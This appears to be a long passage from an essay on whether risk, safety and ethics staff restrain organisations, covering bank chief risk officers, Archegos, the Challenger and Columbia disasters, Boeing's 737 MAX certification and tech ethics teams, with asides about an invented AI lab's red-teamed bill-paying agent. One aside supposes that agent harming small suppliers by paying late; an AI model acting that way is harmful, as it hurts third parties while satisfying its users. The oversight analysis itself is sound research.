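Banks offer some of the best evidence on whether a control function changes what a company does, because many of them appointed a chief risk officer within a few years of each other and all must publish detailed accounts. American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence* reports that the number of America's 25 largest banks with a chief risk officer rose from seven to nineteen over five years in the 2000s.

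Three studies of American banks seem to conflict. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) argued that chief risk officers encouraged banks to hold more of the riskiest derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with stronger risk departments were less exposed to large losses. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) found that legally requiring banks to have a risk committee or a chief risk officer did not make them safer.

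| Study | Banks | What differed between them | Measure of risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pernell and colleagues | 157 largest, 1995–2010 | Having a chief risk officer | Holdings of derivatives | More of the newer kinds, no more of the older kinds |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72 large listed banks, 1995–2010 | Strength of the risk function | Share price falls on the worst days | Smaller falls where the function was stronger |
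| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94 listed banks, 2005–2015 | Being forced by law to create the post or committee | Mainly the volatility of the share price | No effect from committees, and an unreliable sign of more risk from officers |

### More of the newer derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. According to a summary by the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked at the time, banks with a chief risk officer used more swaps, credit derivatives and options traded privately between two parties. These contracts can be hard to sell in a crisis, and the other party may fail to pay. These banks did not use more futures and forwards, which are older and simpler.

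Pernell and colleagues propose two causes. One is the professional agenda that risk officers brought to the job. Risk specialists gained influence during the financial turbulence of the 1980s, lost it in the boom of the 1990s, and won it back by offering to increase profits as well as prevent losses, much like the business partners Mikes interviewed. Their new aim was to maximise risk-adjusted returns, the profit a bank earns for each unit of risk. A bank can improve that ratio while taking more risk in total.

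Suppose a bank's own limit lets it risk losing $1 billion, and it is currently risking $600 million. A cautious officer values the other $400 million as a margin for error, while an officer who wants to maximise returns sees it as unused capacity. In a press release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell says that risk officers came to think such margins did not serve shareholders, and saw derivatives as a way to raise risk to the allowed limits. For example, the bank might buy a credit derivative that pays out if certain loans default. Its modelled risk on those loans then falls from $200 million to $20 million, which leaves room for another $180 million of risk elsewhere. The bank stays within its limit, but if the seller of the derivative fails in a crisis, the bank bears the full risk on the original loans as well as the risk it added.

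The other proposed cause is "organizational licensing". In psychology, moral licensing is the idea that people who have just done something good feel freer to do something bad. Pernell and colleagues apply it to companies. Once a bank has appointed a senior officer to manage risk, other managers may assume that the officer is handling it and police their own behaviour less. Engineers at Calder, the invented AI lab, might similarly stop attacking their own bill-paying agent because they expect the safety team to do it later.

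Only the first cause involves capture, and even then the officers may not have changed their views after taking the job, because their profession had already adopted the new aim. Licensing requires no change in the risk officer. Even a strict officer could leave a bank less safe than before if traders became careless and the officer caught only some of their mistakes. Figures on derivatives cannot distinguish the two causes because they do not show who proposed a trade or whether the risk officer objected.

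JPMorgan's example shows why the comparison across many banks matters. The University of Toronto puts the bank's credit derivatives at $366 million in 2002, the year it promoted a chief risk officer, and at more than $8 billion in 2008. Both figures are a thousand times too small. Data from the OCC, the federal agency that supervises national banks, show $366 billion at the end of 2002, and OCC (2009) shows $8.4 trillion at the end of 2008. Credit derivatives at other American commercial banks grew by about the same factor of 23, excluding Goldman Sachs, whose bank was new to the list, so JPMorgan's growth is little evidence of its risk officer's effect.

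The figures for credit derivatives at Wells Fargo, another of the university's examples, are no more helpful for the end of 2008. The group held $286 billion, up from $5 billion in 2002, but it had just bought Wachovia, whose bank held $301 billion. Wells Fargo's own main bank held only $1.5 billion, less than in 2002.

These totals are also a poor measure of risk. They are notional amounts, which are used to calculate payments, and most of that money never changes hands. If a bank sells protection on $100 million of a company's debt and buys the same protection from someone else, it reports $200 million of credit derivatives. But if the company defaults, the two payments cancel out, provided the other seller can pay. The OCC warns that changes in notional amounts "do not provide useful measures of risk". At the end of 2002, American commercial banks had bought $343 billion of protection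 and sold $291 billion, so as a group they were shedding more credit risk through these contracts than they took on. In the last quarter of 2008, JPMorgan's main bank lost $2.5 billion on its credit trading, or about 0.03% of the notional amount of its credit derivatives.

Banks may also have hired risk officers because they already planned to trade more derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk functions, which fits that explanation. Pernell herself notes that many Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers before the crisis but did not get into nearly as much trouble with derivatives. She suggests that the Canadian officers may have had a different agenda, or that chief executives and investors kept a closer watch on them.

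### Smaller falls on the worst days

Ellul and Yerramilli did not treat all chief risk officers alike. They built an index from six facts about each bank:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether he or she was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in finance
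- whether the committee met more often than the average for all the banks.

A statistical method combined the six according to how they varied together, so the researchers did not have to decide which mattered most.

They focused mainly on tail risk, the risk of rare but large losses. They measured it as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days, about twelve or thirteen days a year. The fall averaged 4.7%. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index than others had 5.4% less tail risk on average, equivalent to a fall of about 4.4% instead of 4.7%. When a bank's own score rose by one standard deviation over time, its tail risk was 13.2% lower on average, equivalent to a fall of about 4.1%.

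Banks that had scored one standard deviation higher in 2005 and 2006 also had 10.64% less tail risk during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008, and a smaller share of bad loans. Ellul and Yerramilli warn against applying this estimate to ordinary years.

By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer, up from 40% in 1994, so most of the differences between banks in the crisis came from the officer's standing and the board's attention. Standing varied a great deal. Over the whole period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of the yearly observations. Banks had to disclose pay only for those five, so in most other cases the researchers had to estimate the officer's pay, usually by assuming it was slightly less than the fifth-best-paid executive's.

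The results are better evidence for attentive boards than for powerful risk officers. When Ellul and Yerramilli examined the two separately, lower tail risk in the crisis was associated mainly with the quality of the board's oversight, while the officer's relative pay was associated mainly with higher profits. Over the longer period, neither measure alone was significantly related to tail risk when they compared each bank with itself over time. Something about the combination seems to matter, but we can't tell what from the index.

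As with risk managers' pay, a bank's general caution might explain both its strong risk department and its lower risk. Some evidence supports this. Banks that did badly in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk departments in the following years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change, even after heavy losses.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this problem by predicting each bank's score from how much other banks of a similar size had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000. They reasoned that reforms at other banks should not affect a bank's later risk except through its own risk function. Higher predicted scores were still linked to lower tail risk. But the link could be misleading if banks of a similar size had something else in common, such as closer supervision. The researchers think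 that strong risk functions restrain banks and that changing attitudes to risk also matter, but they admit that the two are very difficult to separate.

Ellul and Yerramilli's results do not directly contradict those of Pernell and colleagues, even though the two studies cover much the same years. Once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the very large trading operations of the biggest banks, a strong risk function before the crisis did not predict how many derivatives a bank traded during it. Heavier derivatives trading went with slightly lower tail risk, though the difference was too small to matter in practice. A bank could therefore have held more derivatives after appointing a risk officer without being more exposed to a disastrous loss.

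### When the law required the post

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American banking reform after the crisis, gave researchers a better way to study cause and effect. The act and the rules that followed required listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee on the board. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. When a bank created the post only because the law required it, researchers could more easily separate the effect of the post from the bank's own decision to become more cautious.

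Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared 14 banks that had to create a risk committee with 38 that already had one. If the new committees worked, risk should have fallen more at the 14 banks. Risk fell in both groups, but the declines did not differ significantly. They also compared banks on either side of the $10 billion threshold, which should have been similar apart from the requirement, and again found no effect.

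The comparison for chief risk officers was much weaker, because only four banks had to create the post and nineteen already had it. Share price volatility at the four rose relative to the others, by 23% of the typical level. The new officers may not have caused this, because risk had risen more during the crisis at the banks that already had the post and therefore had further to fall afterwards. When the researchers left out 2008 and 2009, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

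In *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (2023), the same researchers describe a later version with data up to 2018. They ran 120 variations of the analysis, using several measures of risk. Of these, 3% showed a significant reduction in risk, 14% showed a significant increase and 83% showed neither. If the law had no effect and the researchers used the usual 5% significance threshold, chance would produce apparent reductions in about 2.5% of independent tests and apparent increases in another 2.5%. The reductions are close to that rate. The increases are more common, but the tests reuse many of the same banks, so they are not 120 separate pieces of evidence.

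A sample this small might well miss a benefit as modest as the one Ellul and Yerramilli found. It also covers only banks that had not created the post or committee voluntarily, and these may have been the least willing to listen to either. The law required the officer to have relevant experience and to report directly to the chief executive and the risk committee, but the researchers could not tell from public documents whether banks complied. They suggest that some banks may have appointed an officer "without giving them any power", although they question how likely that is at companies that regulators supervise so closely. Alternatively, closer attention to risk may have led some banks to take less of it and others to take more, leaving the average unchanged.

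### Power and purpose

The best-supported conclusion from the three studies is that having a chief risk officer does not by itself make a bank safer. There is suggestive evidence that a strong risk function helps. The claim that chief risk officers made banks more dangerous has less support, because it is based on banks' holdings of derivatives, which are a poor measure of danger.

A bank can fill the post of chief risk officer in a way that gives it no independent power. According to American Banker, when JPMorgan's chief risk officer retired in the 2000s, the chief executive did the job himself until the bank found a replacement. During that time, the bank had no separate chief risk officer who could challenge him. The article describes the bank as generally admired for its control of risk at the time, and the chief executive may well have done the job competently.

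Who the officer answers to seems to matter too. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), as summarised by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, while having a risk committee made no difference. Hines and Peters (2015) concluded that risk committees formed voluntarily by financial institutions had a largely symbolic effect. These findings fit the view that a title or a committee achieves little without authority, although share returns are not the same as safety.

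Giving a risk officer more power can also make a bank less safe if the officer wants to use up its whole margin for error. An officer with no influence can do little harm, but one who sits on the executive committee may persuade the bank to go along. The findings of Pernell and colleagues therefore remain worrying despite the problems with their measure. Many reforms that strengthen a control function, such as higher rank, better pay and a seat in strategic discussions, do nothing to ensure that its leader argues for caution.

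Boards also do not always want less risk. In *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues develop a theory in which risk committees are valuable even though nobody expects them to reduce a bank's risk. A committee might, for instance, discover that a bank is taking more risk than its directors intended in property loans and less in loans to small firms. Correcting both would be good risk management and might leave the bank's total risk unchanged. In line with their theory, they found that creating a risk committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average.

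On this view, a risk officer can do the job well without making the bank safer. That may satisfy shareholders, but it is less reassuring for the taxpayers and depositors who bear part of the loss when a bank fails. If they want the officer to keep the bank's risk below the level its shareholders would choose, the law has to set that lower level, because a rule that only requires a bank to have a risk officer lets the bank define the officer's job.

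### How Credit Suisse accommodated Archegos

Credit Suisse's dealings with Archegos Capital Management, the private investment firm of the trader Bill Hwang, left a detailed record of what risk staff do when a client breaks a limit, which public filings and share prices do not show. The Swiss bank lost about $5.5 billion when Archegos collapsed in March 2021. A committee of the bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate, and the bank published the firm's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* that July.

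Archegos used swaps to bet on the shares of a small number of companies. Credit Suisse paid Archegos when the shares rose and collected money from it when they fell. The bank bought the shares itself to cover its side of the bet, so it would lose money if prices fell sharply and Archegos could not pay. The bank's main protection was margin, a deposit that Archegos had to provide.

In 2019 Archegos asked Credit Suisse for a lower margin, or deposit, on its swaps, saying that a rival bank offered one, and Credit Suisse agreed to 7.5%. The bank fixed the deposit when each swap began and did not raise it as the position gained value. If a $100 million position doubled in value, the $7.5 million deposit covered less than 4% of it.

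Two teams were supposed to notice this. One was a first-line group of risk managers inside the business that served hedge funds. The group's head had worked in sales and had managed the bank's relationship with Archegos. The other was the credit risk department, a second-line control function outside the business.

The bank had a $20 million limit on its potential exposure to Archegos, an estimate of what it might lose if the client defaulted in bad conditions. The exposure was more than $200 million by the spring of 2020 and more than $530 million by August. Risk staff saw the breaches and discussed them with the business, but they did not make Archegos reduce its positions. Archegos also broke a limit based on a stress test, which estimated the bank's losses in a hypothetical market crash. The bank responded by switching Archegos to a test with a milder crash. Calder's converted reviewers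 did something similar when they re-examined only the attacks that had succeeded.

In September 2020 a committee of senior business and risk managers at Credit Suisse discussed Archegos and left the business side to negotiate better terms. The committee did not discuss Archegos again until March 2021. In February the business side had proposed a deposit that would rise with the risk, but Archegos kept postponing the conversation. Meanwhile, Credit Suisse paid Archegos $2.4 billion of gains on its swaps and let it add about $1.5 billion of new positions, though at a higher margin. Within days the shares underlying the swaps fell, and Archegos could not pay what it owed.

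Each of these decisions could seem reasonable at the time. Archegos was growing fast and had met its obligations, and a harsh demand might have sent it to another bank. Negotiations were always under way, so risk staff could tell themselves that the problem would soon be solved. But the bank was risking a great deal for little revenue. Archegos brought in less than $20 million in 2020, so the loss equalled more than 270 years of revenue at that rate.

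Paul, Weiss found no fraud. It concluded that the bank's controls had detected the danger, and it blamed both the business and the risk department for failing to act. Its account is limited as evidence because the firm was working for the board, which had an interest in the failure being found lower down the bank. The firm also investigated after the outcome was known. Credit Suisse may have been just as patient with other clients who later paid in full, but those cases would not have led to a report. The case therefore shows how accommodation happens but not how common it is.

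The risk staff are also hard to classify as overruled, dismantled or converted. The report does not describe executives rejecting a demand to cut Archegos off, because the risk department never pressed one that far. The department had grown weaker as less experienced people replaced experienced risk managers who had left. But the credit risk staff had not fully adopted the business's goals, since they still recorded the breaches and asked for improvements. They kept a $20 million limit on the books while the bank's exposure grew to more than 25 times that amount, and they accepted another round of talks whenever the business asked.

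## What did launch and certification deadlines do to safety staff at NASA and Boeing?

NASA lost space shuttles in 1986 and 2003, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. In each case the organisation was trying to keep to a schedule, and its safety staff did not stop it. Official investigators read internal memos and questioned the people who wrote them, but their reports, like the one on Archegos, cover only failures.

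### Challenger's silent safety programme

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the rocket boosters. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching because of the cold. Their managers reversed the advice during a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which oversaw the boosters.

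The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned the safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference before the launch, and no safety representative sat on the team that made the main decisions during the countdown.

NASA had few safety staff working on the shuttle. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of twenty. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the shuttle hardware. NASA declared the shuttle "operational" in 1982. As the number of flights then rose, Marshall's safety workforce shrank, apparently because managers believed that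 routine flights needed less checking.

This left nobody to spot a clear trend in O-ring problems. On the first nine shuttle missions, engineers found one case of damage to the O-rings in the type of joint that later failed on Challenger. From the tenth mission to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half had such damage or a gas leak past the seal. Marshall's head of quality, Wiley Bunn, said the trend "just jumps off the page at you" once the data is put together, but admitted that his staff had the data and had never done so.

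NASA had largely dismantled its shuttle safety function by taking away its staff and leaving it out of decisions. The engineers whom managers overruled on the evening before Challenger's launch worked for Thiokol, the booster's maker, and were not safety staff.

An earlier decision looks more like a case of safety staff coming to share managers' views. Until 1983, NASA's centres had to report problems with flight-critical hardware to the shuttle programme's managers at Johnson Space Center in Houston. Johnson's director of safety, Martin Raines, then submitted a change that ended most of this reporting, including reports on flight safety problems and trends. He later said he was trying to streamline the system because the old rules were not productive once the shuttle was operational. The commission found it hard to understand why a safety director would do this. Raines had evidently accepted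 the programme's view that the shuttle was now routine, but his memo does not show that he wanted it to fly sooner.

### How accepted damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the same records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and attributed the launch to what she called the normalisation of deviance, whereas the popular explanation is that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. In her account, engineers see something the design does not allow, such as a scorched O-ring, conclude after analysis that there is still a margin of safety, and record it as an acceptable risk. When the next flight returns with slightly worse damage, they compare it with the damage they have already accepted instead of with the original design, which allowed none.

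In February 1985 a review of another booster joint, at the nozzle, predicted at most 0.070 inches of erosion on the main O-ring and 0.004 inches on its backup. After a flight that April, engineers measured 0.171 inches on the main O-ring, more than twice the predicted maximum, and 0.032 inches on the backup, eight times the maximum. Marshall placed a formal constraint on the next six launches, but waived it each time and did not tell the programme's senior managers about the constraint. In July its staff assured the head of shuttle flights that testing the joints at a higher pressure would minimise or eliminate the erosion. They had already tested four nozzle joints at that pressure, and all four had eroded.

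In Vaughan's account, the managers believed what they said at these reviews. They followed the agency's procedures, and the engineers who objected the evening before the launch had accepted the O-rings on earlier flights. Nobody had to order anyone to ignore a known danger, but the schedule made studying the problem between flights seem more reasonable than grounding the shuttle.

The evening before the launch is harder to fit into this account. A senior Thiokol executive told the vice president for engineering, who then voted to launch, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. That sounds like pressure, but Vaughan argues that NASA's managers were demanding the same numerical proof they always demanded, and that the engineers' data on cold weather did not meet this standard. The two explanations overlap. The commission itself concluded that managers had come to see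 the seal problems "as unavoidable and an acceptable flight risk", in a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1986). The main disagreement is over whether those managers understood how great the risk was.

A rule against pressuring reviewers would do little to protect a safety team if everyone has lowered the standard together. If Calder releases its bill-paying agent after two successful attacks out of 200 and no customer loses money, its reviewers may accept three next time and four the time after. They would then approve more releases without having adopted speed as a goal. They would not have converted in the strict sense, but customers would face much the same danger as if they had.

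### Columbia and a safety office without its own money

After Challenger, NASA corrected the reporting line at the top by creating a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia nevertheless broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing.

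The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme, which paid for much of their work and controlled most of the information and engineering analysis they needed. A safety officer who doubted the programme's figures therefore had little means of producing better ones. The board found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis. During Columbia's flight, they attended the mission management team's meetings but were passive and gave engineers no separate route for raising concerns.

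Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights. According to *NASA culture at fault*, a Vindicator news report on the board's findings, managers had come to see these strikes as an acceptable abnormality and so were less interested in getting satellite photographs of the wing. Engineers asked for such photographs while Columbia was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

NASA was also working towards a deadline. It had promised to complete the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters gave managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. The board listed schedule pressure, years of tight budgets and the old habit of treating the shuttle as operational among the organisational causes of the accident. The board also drew heavily on Vaughan's work, so its agreement with her is not fully independent support for her theory.

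The safety staff on Columbia raised no objection, so managers did not overrule them. It was engineers who argued for photographs and lost. NASA had kept the safety office but left it without independent money and information, so the office was closer to dismantled than the organisation chart suggested. Its staff had also come to share the programme's view of foam, but there is no good evidence that they wanted to fly sooner. David Woods, a researcher on safety in complex systems, later drew on the findings when he proposed criteria for a safety organisation.

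### Boeing employees who checked for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, does not examine every part of a new airliner. It authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to decide on its behalf whether a design meets its rules. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, these employees were called authorised representatives. A representative might read the test results for a flight control, find that they satisfied a regulation and sign for the FAA, while Boeing still paid her salary and supervised her work. The FAA could keep the riskiest questions for its own engineers, and it issued the final certificate.

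Regulators around the world delegate certification work to manufacturers because manufacturers know their own products best. The FAA has done so for more than fifty years, and American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. But in 2009 the FAA finished moving to a system that gave it less direct contact with the company representatives who do this work. It had previously appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under the new system, Boeing appointed and managed the representatives, and most of their questions reached the FAA through company advisers.

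According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had about 24 engineers, compared with roughly 1,500 representatives at the company.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. On each flight a single faulty sensor set it off repeatedly until the pilots lost control, and 346 people died in the two crashes. The committee found that Boeing's representatives had known about several related problems:

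| When | What representatives did or knew | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | One agreed to a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an older system | Adopted the plan |
| 2015 | One asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | Kept the single sensor |
| 2015–2018 | Several knew that a test pilot had needed over ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator | Continued to assume that pilots would respond quickly |
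| 2016 | One asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Found no breach of requirements and made minor changes |
| 2017 | One knew that a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work on most of the planes | Went on delivering the planes |

The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In most of these cases no rule required them to, and the committee acknowledged that staying silent did not always break the regulations. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report after the crashes had shown which of the many questions raised at Boeing mattered, but much of it is based on Boeing's own emails and test records.

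The representatives who asked about the sensor and the repeated activation had not come to favour faster deployment. Their questions were the right ones, but their colleagues explained the concerns away, which is a mild form of overruling them. The representative in the 2013 case came closer to favouring speed. According to the minutes of that meeting, calling MCAS a new function might mean "a greater certification and training impact", so the representative was agreeing to a description that would attract less scrutiny. Boeing replied that its team had agreed to keep the name MCAS. The committee pointed out that the full record limited the name to internal use.

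The FAA had already seen the problem among more senior staff. Its 2015 settlement with Boeing, which covered thirteen enforcement cases, stipulated that the two most senior people in the company's delegation programme "will not advocate" for Boeing. That is good evidence that officials were serving Boeing's interests when they should have been serving the FAA's, but they were Boeing managers throughout and may never have seen themselves as representing the FAA.

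### The survey on undue pressure

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its representatives about pressure from the rest of the company. Of the more than 520 who took part, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, and 80% of that group had felt it more than once. The survey also found that 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. Respondents mentioned heavy workloads, the schedule, and the confusion of acting as both the FAA's representative and Boeing's technical expert. A whistleblower later gave the results to the committee.

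When the committee asked Boeing's chief executive about the 39%, he replied that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. But people who know how to report pressure may still be afraid to do it.

The survey did not cover what people had approved, so it cannot show how often pressure changed a decision. But it is evidence that the representatives had not, as a group, adopted the company's goals. A reviewer who shares those goals has little reason to see pressure as undue, so those who complained probably still knew that their duties differed from their managers' wishes. The other 61% may have worked for considerate managers, or they may have stopped noticing a conflict. By March 2020 the FAA had opened two investigations into Boeing's delegation programme, which news reports linked to undue pressure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) noted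 the investigations in a letter and urged the agency to pursue them.

FAA managers also overruled objections from the agency's own specialists, siding with Boeing over the protection of the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on another airliner, the 787.

### The chief technical pilot

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. This would save airlines money and let them put the new planes into service quickly. In 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines $1 million for each MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots could not fly both models interchangeably. The House committee estimated that a simulator requirement would have cost Boeing nearly $400 million under this contract, though that figure seems to include planes Southwest had only an option to buy.

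Mark Forkner, who became Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 in 2015, dealt with the FAA group that would decide the level of pilot training. He wrote in 2014 that if Boeing failed to get the lower level, the blame "will be thrown squarely on my shoulders". When a colleague doubted that younger pilots would find a certain skill intuitive, Forkner replied that the colleague was probably right, "but it's the box we're painted into".

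In March 2016, Boeing's managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours, Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. The FAA agreed to the request, but the FAA group that dealt with training did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. In August the group decided that pilots would not need simulator training. Forkner later talked foreign airlines out of requiring it and boasted about how much money he was saving Boeing.

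The Justice Department charged him with fraud in 2021. Prosecutors argued that he had learned of the change to MCAS in November 2016 and hidden it from the FAA. They relied on a message in which he told a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the redesign and that the government was making him a scapegoat. In March 2022 a federal jury in Texas acquitted him on all four counts it considered.

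Prosecutors did not prove that Forkner intended to defraud anyone, but his acquittal does not establish that the FAA had the information it needed. Despite the tone of his emails, he is also a poor example of a safety officer who came to favour faster deployment, because his job was to win approval for the training Boeing wanted. FAA staff were responsible for checking Boeing's case, and they made their decision without knowing how MCAS had changed.

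### Delegation in 2025 and 2026

Congress tightened the system in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve individual representatives and banning interference with their work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegation unit had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and the order of layoffs.

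In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for safety violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, even though the representative had found that the plane did not meet the standards. If the allegation is right, this representative had not come to favour faster delivery, and the pressure described in the 2016 survey had persisted after two crashes and a change in the law.

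The FAA has nevertheless continued to delegate to Boeing. In May 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years. In late September it let Boeing resume issuing the certificates that declare individual planes safe to fly, a task the FAA had taken over for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA were to issue them in alternate weeks. The FAA can therefore compare the faults its own inspectors find with those Boeing's employees report, although any difference could also arise because the two groups inspect different planes.

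## What became of ethics and responsible AI teams at technology companies?

Ethics staff at technology companies usually have no outside authority behind them, unlike Boeing's authorised representatives, who signed on behalf of a regulator. Often no law defines what ethics staff are supposed to protect. Companies created many of these jobs in the late 2010s, when they were responding to scandals such as Cambridge Analytica, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Several of the best-known teams have since disappeared. At Google, the head of one such team reportedly softened her own reviewers' warning about a chatbot.

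### Winning over one product team at a time

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most were what the researchers call "ethics owners", who coordinate a company's work on ethics but depend on other departments to carry it out. Nearly all of them said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed. They had to turn public criticism of the industry into procedures that its engineers and managers would accept. One research leader said colleagues would skip a procedure they saw as a worthless roadblock, "because they don't have to".

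Ethics owners therefore often proposed only what they thought the market would allow. One said that ethics never earns a company money but "can save you a lot of money". This restraint is hard to detect, because someone who never suggests an unwelcome change can get nearly all her suggestions adopted. Metcalf and colleagues also saw a risk that technology companies would come to accept ethical failures as normal, much as NASA came to accept damaged O-rings. NASA at least knew clearly what it must not lose, such as a crew, but technology companies had no comparable list.

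Many people doing responsible AI work lacked the time and seniority for it. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Eleven did the work voluntarily on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Their employers usually acted only under pressure from the media or regulators, so some practitioners would ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

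The researchers also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups wanted employees, oversight committees and board members to be able to veto an AI system without anyone overruling them. The participants attended because they cared about responsible AI, and they were discussing an imaginary company, so the exercise shows what such people want but not whether these vetoes would work.

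*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes what ethics workers do when they have no veto. It draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics workers, from more than 150 people approached. Product teams were usually friendly, but executives rarely gave ethics workers the authority to change a product before its launch, so each worker had to persuade one team at a time. A man the researchers call Dave would find out who had the most influence on a team before presenting his results. Kate, who had worked at several companies, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and told teams she was there to help them make a better product.

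Ethics workers' results depended heavily on who was in the product team. They sometimes gave up on indifferent teams and concentrated on willing ones, which did not necessarily have the most dangerous products. Launch deadlines and targets for revenue and user numbers worked against ethics workers, because harms that had not happened yet were hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

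Ali and colleagues separately contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their own company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some product managers could launch products without ever receiving ethics advice.

Ethics staff resemble the in-house lawyers who promoted their services to managers, but most had less leverage, since a manager who ignores a lawyer may end up in court. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 professionals at eight companies between February and July 2023. Ethics staff could persuade product teams to make a change by warning that regulators might require it or by arguing that it would improve the product. They made much less progress with concerns that fitted neither argument.

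Suppose Calder's bill-paying agent learns that customers are happiest when it pays every supplier on the last legal day. The product works well and is legal, but small suppliers run short of cash. A reviewer who can appeal only to quality and compliance has no argument for protecting them.

An ethics worker who spends years justifying her work as quality and compliance might come to believe that ethics requires nothing more, just as the complaint handlers Edelman studied treated discrimination as bad management. The interviews offer little evidence that this happened. Many interviewees complained about the limits on their work, so they had presumably not accepted them. But the researchers found some interviewees through referrals from others in the field, and someone who had adopted the product team's goals would have less reason to join a study of obstacles to ethics. Such studies are therefore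 likely to miss people whose views have changed in this way.

Later research is a little more encouraging about the status of this work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies. More than 120 mentioned that companies often gave responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Since 2023, however, researchers have found more dedicated jobs and more routine testing. Earlier tests for bias often depended on one determined employee. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Most of the studies relied on what staff told interviewers, and only two included controlled experiments.

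Dedicated testers can still lack influence. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who worked in or close to red teaming (attacking an AI system to find its faults). They concluded that resistance and inertia inside organisations made the testing less effective, and that some subtler risks to vulnerable users became visible only after release.

Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and argues that competition can leave ethics reviewers without influence even while their committees and policies stay in place. The comparison relies on public documents, which seldom reveal what reviewers recommended, though journalists did find this out for one Google product.

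### Google's review of Bard

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led one of Google's AI ethics groups, a research team, until Gebru left in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021, after a dispute over research into the risks of large language models. Both said Google had fired them. Google said that Gebru had resigned and that it had dismissed Mitchell for breaking its code of conduct. Losing both leaders partly dismantled the team, although Google then reorganised it and promised to double its AI ethics staff.

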